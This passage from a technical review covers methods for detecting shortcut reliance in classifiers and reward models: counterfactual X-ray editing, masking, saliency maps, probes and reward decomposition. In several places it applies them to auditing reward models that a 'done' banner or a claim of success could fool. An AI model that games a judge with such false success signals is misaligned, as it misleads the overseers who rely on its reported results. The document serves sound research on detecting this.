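| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
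| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |

The pacemaker classifier with balanced training shows why an audit needs a baseline. Its average signed changes were close to zero, but individual predictions still moved by 0.12 in absolute terms, presumably because of side effects of the editing. At 75%, the absolute change was only 0.03 higher, although removing a pacemaker lowered the prediction by 0.14 on average. The signed averages were therefore better at detecting moderate reliance.

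The drain results depend heavily on whether the edit inserts or removes drains. Inserting drains shifted the most biased classifier by 0.22, but removing them shifted it by only 0.04, so an auditor who only removed drains might have passed it. Some removals may have been incomplete. Weng and colleagues explain that most failed edits occur because the steering stops as soon as the guiding classifier's prediction changes, which can be before the image has changed enough.

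### When the disease changes too

A generator trained on hospital images may learn that drains and pneumothoraces go together. If it erases the pneumothorax along with the drain, even a perfect classifier will change its answer, and the audit will wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the drain. Weng's team tried to prevent this by training the classifier that guides the edits only on diseased patients, so that it couldn't use the disease to recognise the drain.

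*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports the same fault in the other direction. A diffusion model asked to remove a pneumothorax sometimes removed the drain as well. The paper's remedy uses two masks, one for the region to change and one for the region to keep. The program steers the image only inside the first mask and restores the region inside the second after every step. Everything else may adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam. The method assumes that the two features mostly don't overlap, but a drain sits in the same space as the escaped air, so keeping the drain could also keep a little of the pneumothorax.

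Editing can produce discordant cases, which the previous section showed are often too scarce. The real test set had only 16 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 628. A pneumothorax classifier was right on 93.3% of the ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. These edits removed the disease and kept the drain, so they test whether a model lowers its prediction when the disease is gone. Measuring reliance on the drain requires the reverse, changing the drain and keeping the disease status fixed.

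Someone has to draw a mask, but many editing tools need only a text prompt. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses such a prompt to add a finding to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts, and they judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have contained them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in 76% and 70%, and the team dropped them from the rest of the study.

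The readers also found enlarged hearts that nobody had requested. These appeared in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes such fluid. But they also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings.

In the audit that followed, Cooke and colleagues added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and scored the edited images with four published models. In every model, the predictions for the other findings rose too, which they take as a sign of shortcut learning. But if 40% of the images with an added lung mass also show an enlarged heart, a perfect detector of enlarged hearts would go from 0% to 40% positive without relying on the mass. Only a rise beyond what the readers saw in the images is evidence of a shortcut. The evidence is therefore stronger for findings that the readers rarely saw when the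 edit had not requested them. The four models also reacted very differently to the same kind of edit, which suggests that unrequested changes don't fully explain the rise.

Unrequested changes are common in other editors too. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that editing a finding in a chest X-ray with a standard method also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex, and presents a method that reduces these shifts. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) still lists unintended changes as a critical unresolved problem. Language models that rewrite text to change one attribute can also unintentionally change others.

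Automated checks are cheaper than radiologists, but the result depends on which classifier does the checking. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a generator that can change the camera view, the patient's apparent age or sex, or whether the image shows an effusion (fluid around the lung). The paper uses six public classifiers to check whether the effusion edits worked. On the same images, the success rate ranged from 32% to 47% depending on the classifier. The competing generators ranked in nearly the same order under all six, so the check is more useful for choosing a generator than for confirming that its edits worked.

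Xing's team also checked whether edits to other attributes preserved the disease. After RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier still gave the original effusion status for 73% of images, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. All these edits came from the same generator, so changing the view seems to have disturbed the signs of effusion more than changing sex or age did. Part of the difference may come from the team's use of separate effusion classifiers for the two views.

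### Generator traces and impossible images

Even an edit that doesn't change the disease can mislead, because the generator may add faint patterns that a classifier reacts to. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may contain changes invisible to human readers. They also note that their readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high. Without that comparison, we don't know how often the readers would have called a real X-ray unrealistic.

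Other faults are easy to see. When Pérez-García and colleagues tried an earlier method that changed only the masked region, adding an opaque patch of lung next to the heart left a dark gap between the two. An unmasked method did worse on images from a hospital collection that the generator had not trained on. In one example it failed to remove the pneumothorax, made the drain look more like a wire, and added parts of a face and arms. The team suggests that the generator makes unfamiliar images look more like its training data. A classifier's output on such an image is weak evidence of how it classifies real patients' images.

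To test for these problems, Pérez-García and colleagues scored the same edited images with a second classifier that they expected to be less biased. They had trained it on a different collection, both to detect pneumothorax and to outline the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the ordinary images and 81.7% on the edited ones, where the first classifier's accuracy fell to 17.9%. If the editing had made the images unreadable, both classifiers should have failed.

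They repeated the check with COVID-19. The first classifier had learned from positive cases in one collection and negative cases in another, so it could succeed by recognising the source. When the team edited out the signs of disease, this classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5%. A second classifier, whose positive and negative cases came from the same source, scored 74.4% on the ordinary test and 76.0% on the edited images. This check requires a model known to rely less on the indicator, and an auditor of a new reward model may not have one.

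The best control is a copy of the image that the same generator has reproduced with every attribute unchanged. This copy has the generator's traces but the original content, so the auditor can measure the effect of the traces and subtract it. Mirroring or recolouring the image tests whether the model reacts to disturbances in general, but it doesn't show the effect of the traces because it doesn't add any.

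### A planted link of known strength

An auditor can also test the audit by planting shortcuts of known strength in a series of models and checking whether the measured reliance changes with that strength. Weng's team did this at three strengths and Xing's team at ten.

Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusions, using data in which they had deliberately linked effusions to the X-ray view. In a PA view, the X-rays enter through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. In an AP view, they enter through the front, often with the patient lying down. The researchers varied the probability that an image with an effusion was a PA view from 0.50 to 0.95. At 0.95, effusions appeared in 81% of the PA training images and 0.6% of the AP ones.

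The team then scored each test image, a copy with the view switched by RadCF, and a control copy with a simple change such as mirroring or altered colour. Switching the view changed the classifier's decision on 11% of images when the link was weakest and 47% when it was strongest. The rate rose fairly steadily in between (rank correlation 0.94), while the rate for the control copies stayed flat.

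The control copies had not gone through the generator, so they can't rule out that traces of the generator caused the 11%. They also can't rule out that switching the view altered the effusion. But the editing method was the same at all ten strengths, so neither problem easily explains a rise of 36 percentage points. A strongly biased classifier could also be more sensitive to generator traces, and a control copy from RadCF with the view unchanged would have tested that.

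The 11% may also include some decisions that changed because the model relied on the view, rather than because of editing error. Even at 0.50, effusions appeared in 17.9% of the PA training images and 9.9% of the AP ones, so the view still carried some information about the disease.

The AUROC on unedited images was a much weaker warning sign. It stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. It declined as the link grew stronger, but an auditor could not have told from the decline that the camera view was responsible. If the test images had had the same link as the strongest training set, the AUROC might not have declined, because a classifier that used only the view would reach about 0.96.

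### Retraining on edited images

Edited images can also help remove a shortcut. If the training data contain the same patient in both views with the same diagnosis, the view predicts the label less well. Xing and colleagues tested this with the planted link at three strengths. The table gives the share of decisions that changed when they switched the view and the difference in AUROC between the two views on unedited images.

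| Planted link | Decisions changed, ordinary training | Decisions changed, with edited images added | AUROC difference between views, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.0% | 8.5% | 0.081 |
| 0.75 | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 59.3% | 11.5% | 0.084 |

When the link between view and diagnosis was strongest, adding edited images cut the share of changed decisions from 59.3% to 11.5%. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis cut it only to 46.8%, and ordinary cropping, rotation and recolouring didn't lower it. But the AUROC on real images rose only from 0.70 to 0.71 with the edited images, so the classifier did not become much better at detecting effusions. The 59.3% also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

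The AUROC difference between views (last column) barely moved, although reliance on the view increased about eightfold. Within one view, every image has the same cue, so relying on it raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves their ranking unchanged. Stratified testing that compares AUROC within each group can therefore miss a shortcut completely. Measuring false alarms and missed cases in each group at a fixed threshold would be more likely to reveal it.

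If the same generator supplies both the training images and the audit images, a classifier could pass the audit by learning to handle that generator's edits while still relying on the real indicator. Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of RadCF for retraining and another for auditing. The two versions share a basic design, so they may share some errors, and a different kind of generator would be a stricter test.

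Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod for both purposes. After they trained a classifier on real and edited X-rays, adding one finding had much less effect on its predictions for the others, but this result alone could be circular. Tests on real images give independent support, with AUROC rising by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% for five of the six findings in external ones. RoentMod's underlying model was trained on a second hospital collection that was not used to train the comparison classifier, so some of the gain may have come from that extra data rather than from the loss of a shortcut.

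The retraining also introduced a new error. Because each edited image had only one added finding, the classifier learned to predict other findings less often when one was present. Cooke and colleagues call this a "reverse" shortcut, and suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the classifier. The cause is the same sampling problem as in the planting experiments, but here it arose in data made to correct a shortcut.

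### Reading a large shift and a null result

A large shift in reward after an edit proves that the model is sensitive to that edit. Before attributing the shift to the indicator, the auditor has to show that the outcome stayed the same and that a control edit has a much smaller effect. Whether the reliance is a fault depends on the three conditions from the first section.

A null result is easier to over-interpret, because the edit may have failed or the sample may be too small. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove medical devices, a classifier confirmed the change in only 73% of images. Even if none of 130 decisions flips, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true flip rate extends to 2.8%.

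Even a successful edit on a large sample can rule out reliance only on the indicator the auditor edited, in the form the auditor used. Winkler, Sies and colleagues superimposed scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 130 skin lesions. Four lowered a melanoma classifier's specificity (the share of benign moles it correctly classified as benign) to between 0% and 43.9%, and the others had no such effect. An auditor who had tried only one of the other designs would have concluded that the classifier ignored scale bars.

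A model can also rely on two indicators when either one is enough on its own. Suppose a judge accepts any attempt that has either a "done" banner or a closing claim of success. If an attempt has both, removing only one changes nothing, so testing each removal separately would show no reliance. Removing both would reveal the reliance, because the judge would then reject the attempt. Adding either one to a failed attempt that has neither would also reveal it, because the judge would then accept the attempt, which is a good reason to test insertions as well as removals.

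## What does masking an indicator show, and what does it miss?

Masking means covering or removing the indicator without trying to make the result look natural. It is easier than most counterfactual edits because it needs no image generator. Researchers use the word for three tests that measure different things. An auditor can cover the indicator when scoring cases with a finished model, retrain the model without the indicator, or train a model on the indicator alone. A common variant of the last test trains the model on everything except what it should judge, such as chest X-rays with the lungs removed.

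The earlier example of 1,000 attempts shows how the answers differ. A "done" banner agreed with the outcome in 95% of the attempts. One model used only the banner, and another ignored it and was right 85% of the time. Suppose a model retrained without the banner is also right 85% of the time.

| Test | Banner reader | Model that ignores the banner |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 95% | 85% |
| Banner covered at test time | 50% | 85% |
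| Retrained without the banner | 85% | 85% |
| Trained on the banner alone | 95% | 95% |

With the banner covered, the banner reader rejects every attempt, so it judges only the failures correctly. This is the only masked test that distinguishes the two models. Retraining measures how well a model can do the task without the banner, and training on the banner alone measures how much the banner reveals about the outcome. Both measure properties of the data, so they don't show what a finished model uses.

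### A covered input is an unfamiliar input

Covering an indicator at test time gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on, a drawback the table does not show. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a flatworm photo with patches removed. Whichever patches were missing, a standard image classifier gave a wrong answer such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "crossword puzzle", which a grid of blank squares somewhat resembles. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) introduced the name "missingness bias" for this effect. A drop in a reward model's score after masking may therefore come from the black rectangle rather than the loss of the indicator.

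The simplest check is to cover an equal area elsewhere, as with a control edit. The choice of fill also matters. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that grey patches disturb a classifier less than black ones, and that a network trained on images with grey patches is much less affected by them, though the paper calls such training only a partial solution. The training also produces a different network, which is a problem if the auditor wants to study the original.

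### X-rays without lungs

In early 2020, many published COVID-19 classifiers learned from data in which every positive X-ray came from one public collection and the negatives came from others, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, resized images from four collections so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, and trained a small network to identify the collection. With most of the lungs hidden, the AUROC for telling the COVID-19 collection from each of the others was 0.93 to 0.99. For comparison, they cite a well-known network that scored 0.76 at telling pneumonia from healthy lungs with the lungs visible.

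Maguolo and Nanni then trained the network to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, and took the negative test images from the third. The lungs were still covered, so a fair test should have given about 0.5. The results were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, depending on the collection left out. The 0.36 is no more reassuring than 0.64 would be, because the collection left out in that test consisted of children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the other negatives that the network tended to label them COVID-19. They recommend that every study using these COVID-19 images also report how well a network can recognise the source.

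### Skin images without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the evidence for melanoma in steps. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a box, then enlarged the box to hide the lesion's size. They trained and tested a separate network on each version, so no network was tested on an unfamiliar mask. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The table gives the AUROC on 2,594 images from a public archive.

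| Visible part of the lesion | Original surroundings | Surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| None, box fitted to the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| None, box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

Even with the largest box, the network scored higher than the 0.67 that 157 dermatologists had scored on complete images. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists saw a different set of 100 images. As a sanity check, the team trained a network on entirely black images, and it scored 0.50.

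### From available to used

If a network can diagnose from the surroundings alone, the surroundings contain a cue, but a network given the whole image may still rely on the lungs or the lesion. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee therefore examined classifiers trained on complete X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, taken from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

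DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, they swapped the small letters that mark the left or right side between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets, so this cue still predicted the label in the outside data. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, and that testing at other hospitals is not enough to reveal the problem.

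A more recent study, *Mask of truth*, runs most of these tests on the same data. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) made five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection: the complete images, two versions without the lungs and two with only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the lungs' outline and the other formed a box around them. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five. For effusion, networks trained and tested on images without the whole lung box reached an AUROC of 0.85, while a simple model given the patient's sex, year of birth and X-ray view reached 0.72. Networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs.

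In that last comparison, the networks could still have used some real signs of disease, because an outline mask leaves the heart in view and an effusion collects around the lung, where it may lie outside the outline. The team therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked images. Of 35 findings in images without the lungs, the resident identified two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The sample is small and had only one reader, but the result makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs. The cues also transferred poorly to an American collection, where networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the five conditions tested.

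### One indicator, many copies

Christiano and colleagues masked indicators before training, which prevents reliance on them but does not measure it. Besides covering the score, ship count and speedometer, they stopped telling the Atari agent when it lost a life or a game ended, so play became one continuous episode. In the simulated robot tasks, a fall brought a penalty, which the reward model had to learn, instead of ending the episode.

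Agents could still learn the games with the score masked. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 comparisons labelled by a program matched or nearly matched training on the true reward, but in Breakout and Space Invaders the agents improved without ever catching up. Every reward model learned from masked screens, so these results don't show how much of the shortfall came from the masks. Ibarz and colleagues also hid the score, and hiding a frame's position in the video from a robot reward model follows the same idea.

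The main weakness of masking is that hiding one indicator leaves others that carry part of the same information. If the score is hidden, the ship count still changes when the player shoots a ship. If both are hidden, the end of an episode still reveals that the player has died.

Masking an indicator can mislead an auditor when another indicator duplicates it. In the worked example from the section on training, a "task complete" message was right in 98% of pairs and received a weight of 3.89, while a quality cue was right in 90% and received 2.20. Suppose that a banner now always appears with the message. Training determines only the sum of their two weights, and a very small penalty on squared weights splits it evenly, giving each about 1.95. If an auditor masks the banner on the finished model, the quality cue outweighs the message, so good work without the message beats poor work with it.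 This suggests that the banner caused the problem, but if the developer retrains without the banner, the message's weight rises to 3.89 and the poor work wins again. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 98% for both the original and the retrained model.

Removing one cue can do harm even if no other weight changes. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a model whose cues make independent errors, and removes a cue by randomising it in the training data instead of blacking it out. Let $s_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$ be the strength of a cue that is right with probability $p_j$ in training. When the quality cue is right, the model's answer is correct only if

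$$s_{\text{quality}} + \sum_{\text{cues that agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{cues that mislead}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums include only the cues still in use. Suppose the message misleads, but quality and one other cue of equal strength are right. The total is $2.20 + 2.20 - 3.89 = 0.51$, so the model is correct. Without the other cue the total is $-1.69$, and the model is wrong.

In this model, removing cues never makes the worst group of cases worse, and some cues can remain as long as quality outweighs them combined. A quality cue that is right 90% of the time outweighs five leftover cues that are each right 60% of the time ($5 \times 0.405 \approx 2.03$), but not six.

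Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures and 0% on the worst group. Randomising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. When another cue still pointed to the wrong label, randomising a cue that had pointed to the right one lowered accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on average.

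With eight planted cues, changing one at a time seldom altered a decision, because the other seven together outweighed it. Counting changed decisions detected none of the cues in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's score detected all eight in every run. This is a good reason to report a reward model's mean shift in score as well as its flip rate.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that, on photographs, reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. They proposed a training method, Last Layer Ensemble, that deals with several shortcuts at once. Copies of a cue can also form inside the model. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replaced a classifier's internal states at the location of a cue with states from a matching image without it. This undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but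 not in later ones, so a mask works best on the input itself.

Some copies of the indicator may be impossible to list. Bissoto's team labelled seven artefacts by hand in the skin images, including rulers, ink, hair and gel bubbles, and found that each was only weakly correlated with the diagnosis. Weak cues can add up. If seven independent cues are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 71% of the time. But the team thinks the networks more likely used differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

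*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such differences using networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative images, the property it detects is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

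A developer who has masked every known indicator can check for others by adapting Maguolo and Nanni's test and training a model on trajectories with the work itself removed. If this model still predicts success, either at least one indicator remains unmasked or the masks themselves reveal the outcome.

### Masks that give the answer away

For example, in the last two rows of the skin-lesion table's right-hand column, a box hides the lesion and an average image replaces the rest, leaving almost nothing except the box's size and position. The AUROCs are still 0.670 and 0.598. Even the large box follows the lesion's position and grows when a lesion is too big for it. Some of the 0.711 AUROC with the original skin may therefore come from the box.

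Sourget and colleagues found a stronger effect in photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, and a network given only the disc scored 0.78, compared with 0.58 for one given everything else. The gap suggests that the disc network used the right region, but it was also very sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. When the team enlarged the masks for only one class of images, the disc network separated the classes perfectly, even at the smallest enlargement.

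The problem is worst when the mask differs from image to image. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) studied tests that delete the pixels an explanation method has marked as important and then retrain. A network that saw only the pattern of deleted pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. The paper proposes filling the gaps with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern hard to recover. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this method depends on properties of images, so it doesn't carry over to other kinds of data.

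A fixed mask avoids the problem more simply. If a developer blacks out the same corner of every recording, whether or not it contained a banner, the black patch carries no information. A patch added only where there was a banner would still show which recordings had one. The mask also has to be identical across sources, as Ibarz and colleagues discovered when their score patch sat in a slightly different place in the demonstrations.

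### Masks that hide real evidence

*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) hid everything outside the lungs to keep two networks from using the background. Tight masks lowered the performance of both, probably because they also removed the edges of the lungs and the area around the heart, where some diseases show. Masks with a margin around the lungs lowered it less, but they also leave some of the background visible, so the width of the margin is a compromise.

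Bissoto's team raises the same concern about skin, since the area around a lesion may provide real context for the diagnosis. The fall from 0.863 to 0.815 when they replaced the surroundings could therefore reflect the loss of a shortcut, of useful evidence, or of both. Retraining alone can't separate these possibilities, so an auditor needs discordant cases. The team built "trap sets", in which the seven artefacts predict one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. A model that uses the artefacts does badly on such a test, and the auditor doesn't have to mask anything.

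## Can saliency maps and other views inside the model find an indicator nobody suspected?

Trap sets, grouping and editing work only if someone has already listed the artefacts. A model trained with the work itself removed can show that some cue remains, but not which one. Researchers have therefore looked for candidate cues inside trained models, or used other models to describe what a reward model rewards. A fair test of these methods is to plant an indicator, keep it secret from the auditor, and see whether the method finds it without also flagging models that don't use it. Few studies have come close to running such a test.

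### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, pointed Michaud and colleagues to the score display in Seaquest, but a score display is easy to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a cue in one class of training images. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

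The team first tested which models relied on the cue by adding it to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counting how many moved to the cue's class. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved whichever cue was added. The team then compared each model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

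| Type of map | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But on the dog photographs, they highlighted it almost as strongly for models that didn't use it as for models that did, and the plain gradient map highlighted it more strongly for models that didn't. These figures are similarities, so they don't give a false-alarm rate, but an auditor looking at one model's maps would have little chance of telling whether that model used the tag. The maps can't reveal the tag if none of the auditor's images contain it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

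Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some participants saw only its predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three, so the explanations made people a little more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it. When the team warned participants about possible cues, only the TCAV group rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, but TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of.

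*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods of every type. Either way, the auditor can only suspect a highlighted region until editing or masking it changes the reward model's score.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

A probe is a small model trained to predict an attribute from another network's internal state. If it succeeds, the network encodes the attribute. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, notes that probes often recover patients' sensitive attributes. But a network can encode an attribute without using it to make predictions.

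Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test that distinguishes encoding information from relying on it. They first trained networks to detect effusion on chest X-rays, froze them, and trained a probe to predict the patient's age. The probe was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion networks therefore encoded some information about age. Their error rates also varied with age, but these results don't show whether the encoded information caused that variation.

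The team then changed how strongly the networks encoded age. They gave each network a second output that predicted age, and scaled the effect of its errors on the shared layers during training. A positive scale pushes the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative scale pushes it to discard age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 scales with five random starts each. For each network, they measured the probe's error and how steeply the detection and false-alarm rates changed with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should have rates that vary less with age, so the probe's error and the steepness should be negatively correlated.

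The team repeated the test after removing selected patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion.

| Training data | Gap in mean age, with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Link removed | Close to zero | +0.12 | 0.22 |

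The test detected the strengthened link and raised no alarm when the link was absent. One balanced dataset is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but a 5% significance threshold should produce a false alarm in about one in 20 such datasets by chance.

The same experiment shows that a probe alone can mislead. Among networks where the probe's error in predicting age was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data. The networks encoded age about equally well, but only those trained on biased data relied on it heavily.

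Brown and colleagues also tested a skin classifier that performed worse on older patients with acne. It encoded age strongly, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.075), so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But that correlation is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the two cases are less clearly different than the conclusions suggest.

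A developer could use the same method on a reward model by varying how strongly it encodes a success message and checking whether the false-pass rate changes too. This would require training many versions of the model. It would also require labelling every case for the message, so the method can't find an indicator that nobody has named. The result would describe the training setup as a whole, so an auditor would still need discordant cases or edits to find out whether one finished reward model relies on the message.

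Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a cheaper intervention that needs no retraining. They took a reward model's final internal state for texts with some feature and for matched texts without it, and used the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each state $h$:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

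Many reward models compute the score from the final state $h$ with a single set of weights $w$, as $w^\top h$. Removing the direction $p$ lowers the score by $(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The first factor is how strongly the model encodes the feature in this text, and the second is how much the score depends on that direction. A probe measures only the first. If the second is zero, the direction has no effect on the score, however well the model encodes the feature.

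Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, which lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. Removing the matching direction reduced this penalty in all five. The method also reduced biases related to answer length and position. It was much less effective against sycophancy and preferences for the writing style of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't capture well. An auditor who removes one direction and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

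### Labelling many features at once

Instead of testing one suspect, an auditor can label texts for many features and see which ones predict the reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a public reward model and 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic. They call the features that developers want to reward "target" features and the unintended ones "spoiler" features. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The team then fitted the reward $r$ of each text $t$ as

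$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever both texts in pair $i$ share, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how much reward goes with a feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

The team compared the model before and after training on these pairs. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 (final rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2). The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but remained among the largest. A large coefficient doesn't prove that the model rewards eloquence itself. As in stratified testing, eloquent texts may also be better in ways that none of the 19 labels capture.

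Revel and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels didn't change. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked as people had fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. Making the preferred text less positive, or the rejected text more positive, raised the odds of a new ranking error by 12% to 13%. The coefficient for eloquence may therefore have been a false positive, or the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

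Revel and colleagues planted no indicator, so their study can't show how many the method would miss. The method also can't find a feature missing from the list, and they acknowledge that they had no systematic way to identify spoilers. Some of the labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

### Rewards that ignore the question

An indicator such as "task complete" can appear in an answer to almost any request. If a reward model prefers answers containing it whatever the user asked, that preference should survive a change of question. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired answers with random questions from the same data and scored them with a strong public reward model. The score gaps between answers stayed centred on their original values.

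They split each gap into a part that depends only on the answers and a part that also needs the question, or prompt. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta r$ be the reward gap under question $x$. The prompt-free gap is the number $g$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - g)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The average gives more weight to questions that were more likely to produce these answers. After subtracting $g$, the model favors neither answer on average across the possible questions. If the gap is 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 under three equally likely questions, $g$ is 2.0, and only 0.5 of the gap under the third question depends on what the user asked. An ordinary average would give the same result here, but one extreme value could dominate it. With gaps of 1.5, 2 and 100, the ordinary average is 34.5, while $g$ is about 2.9.

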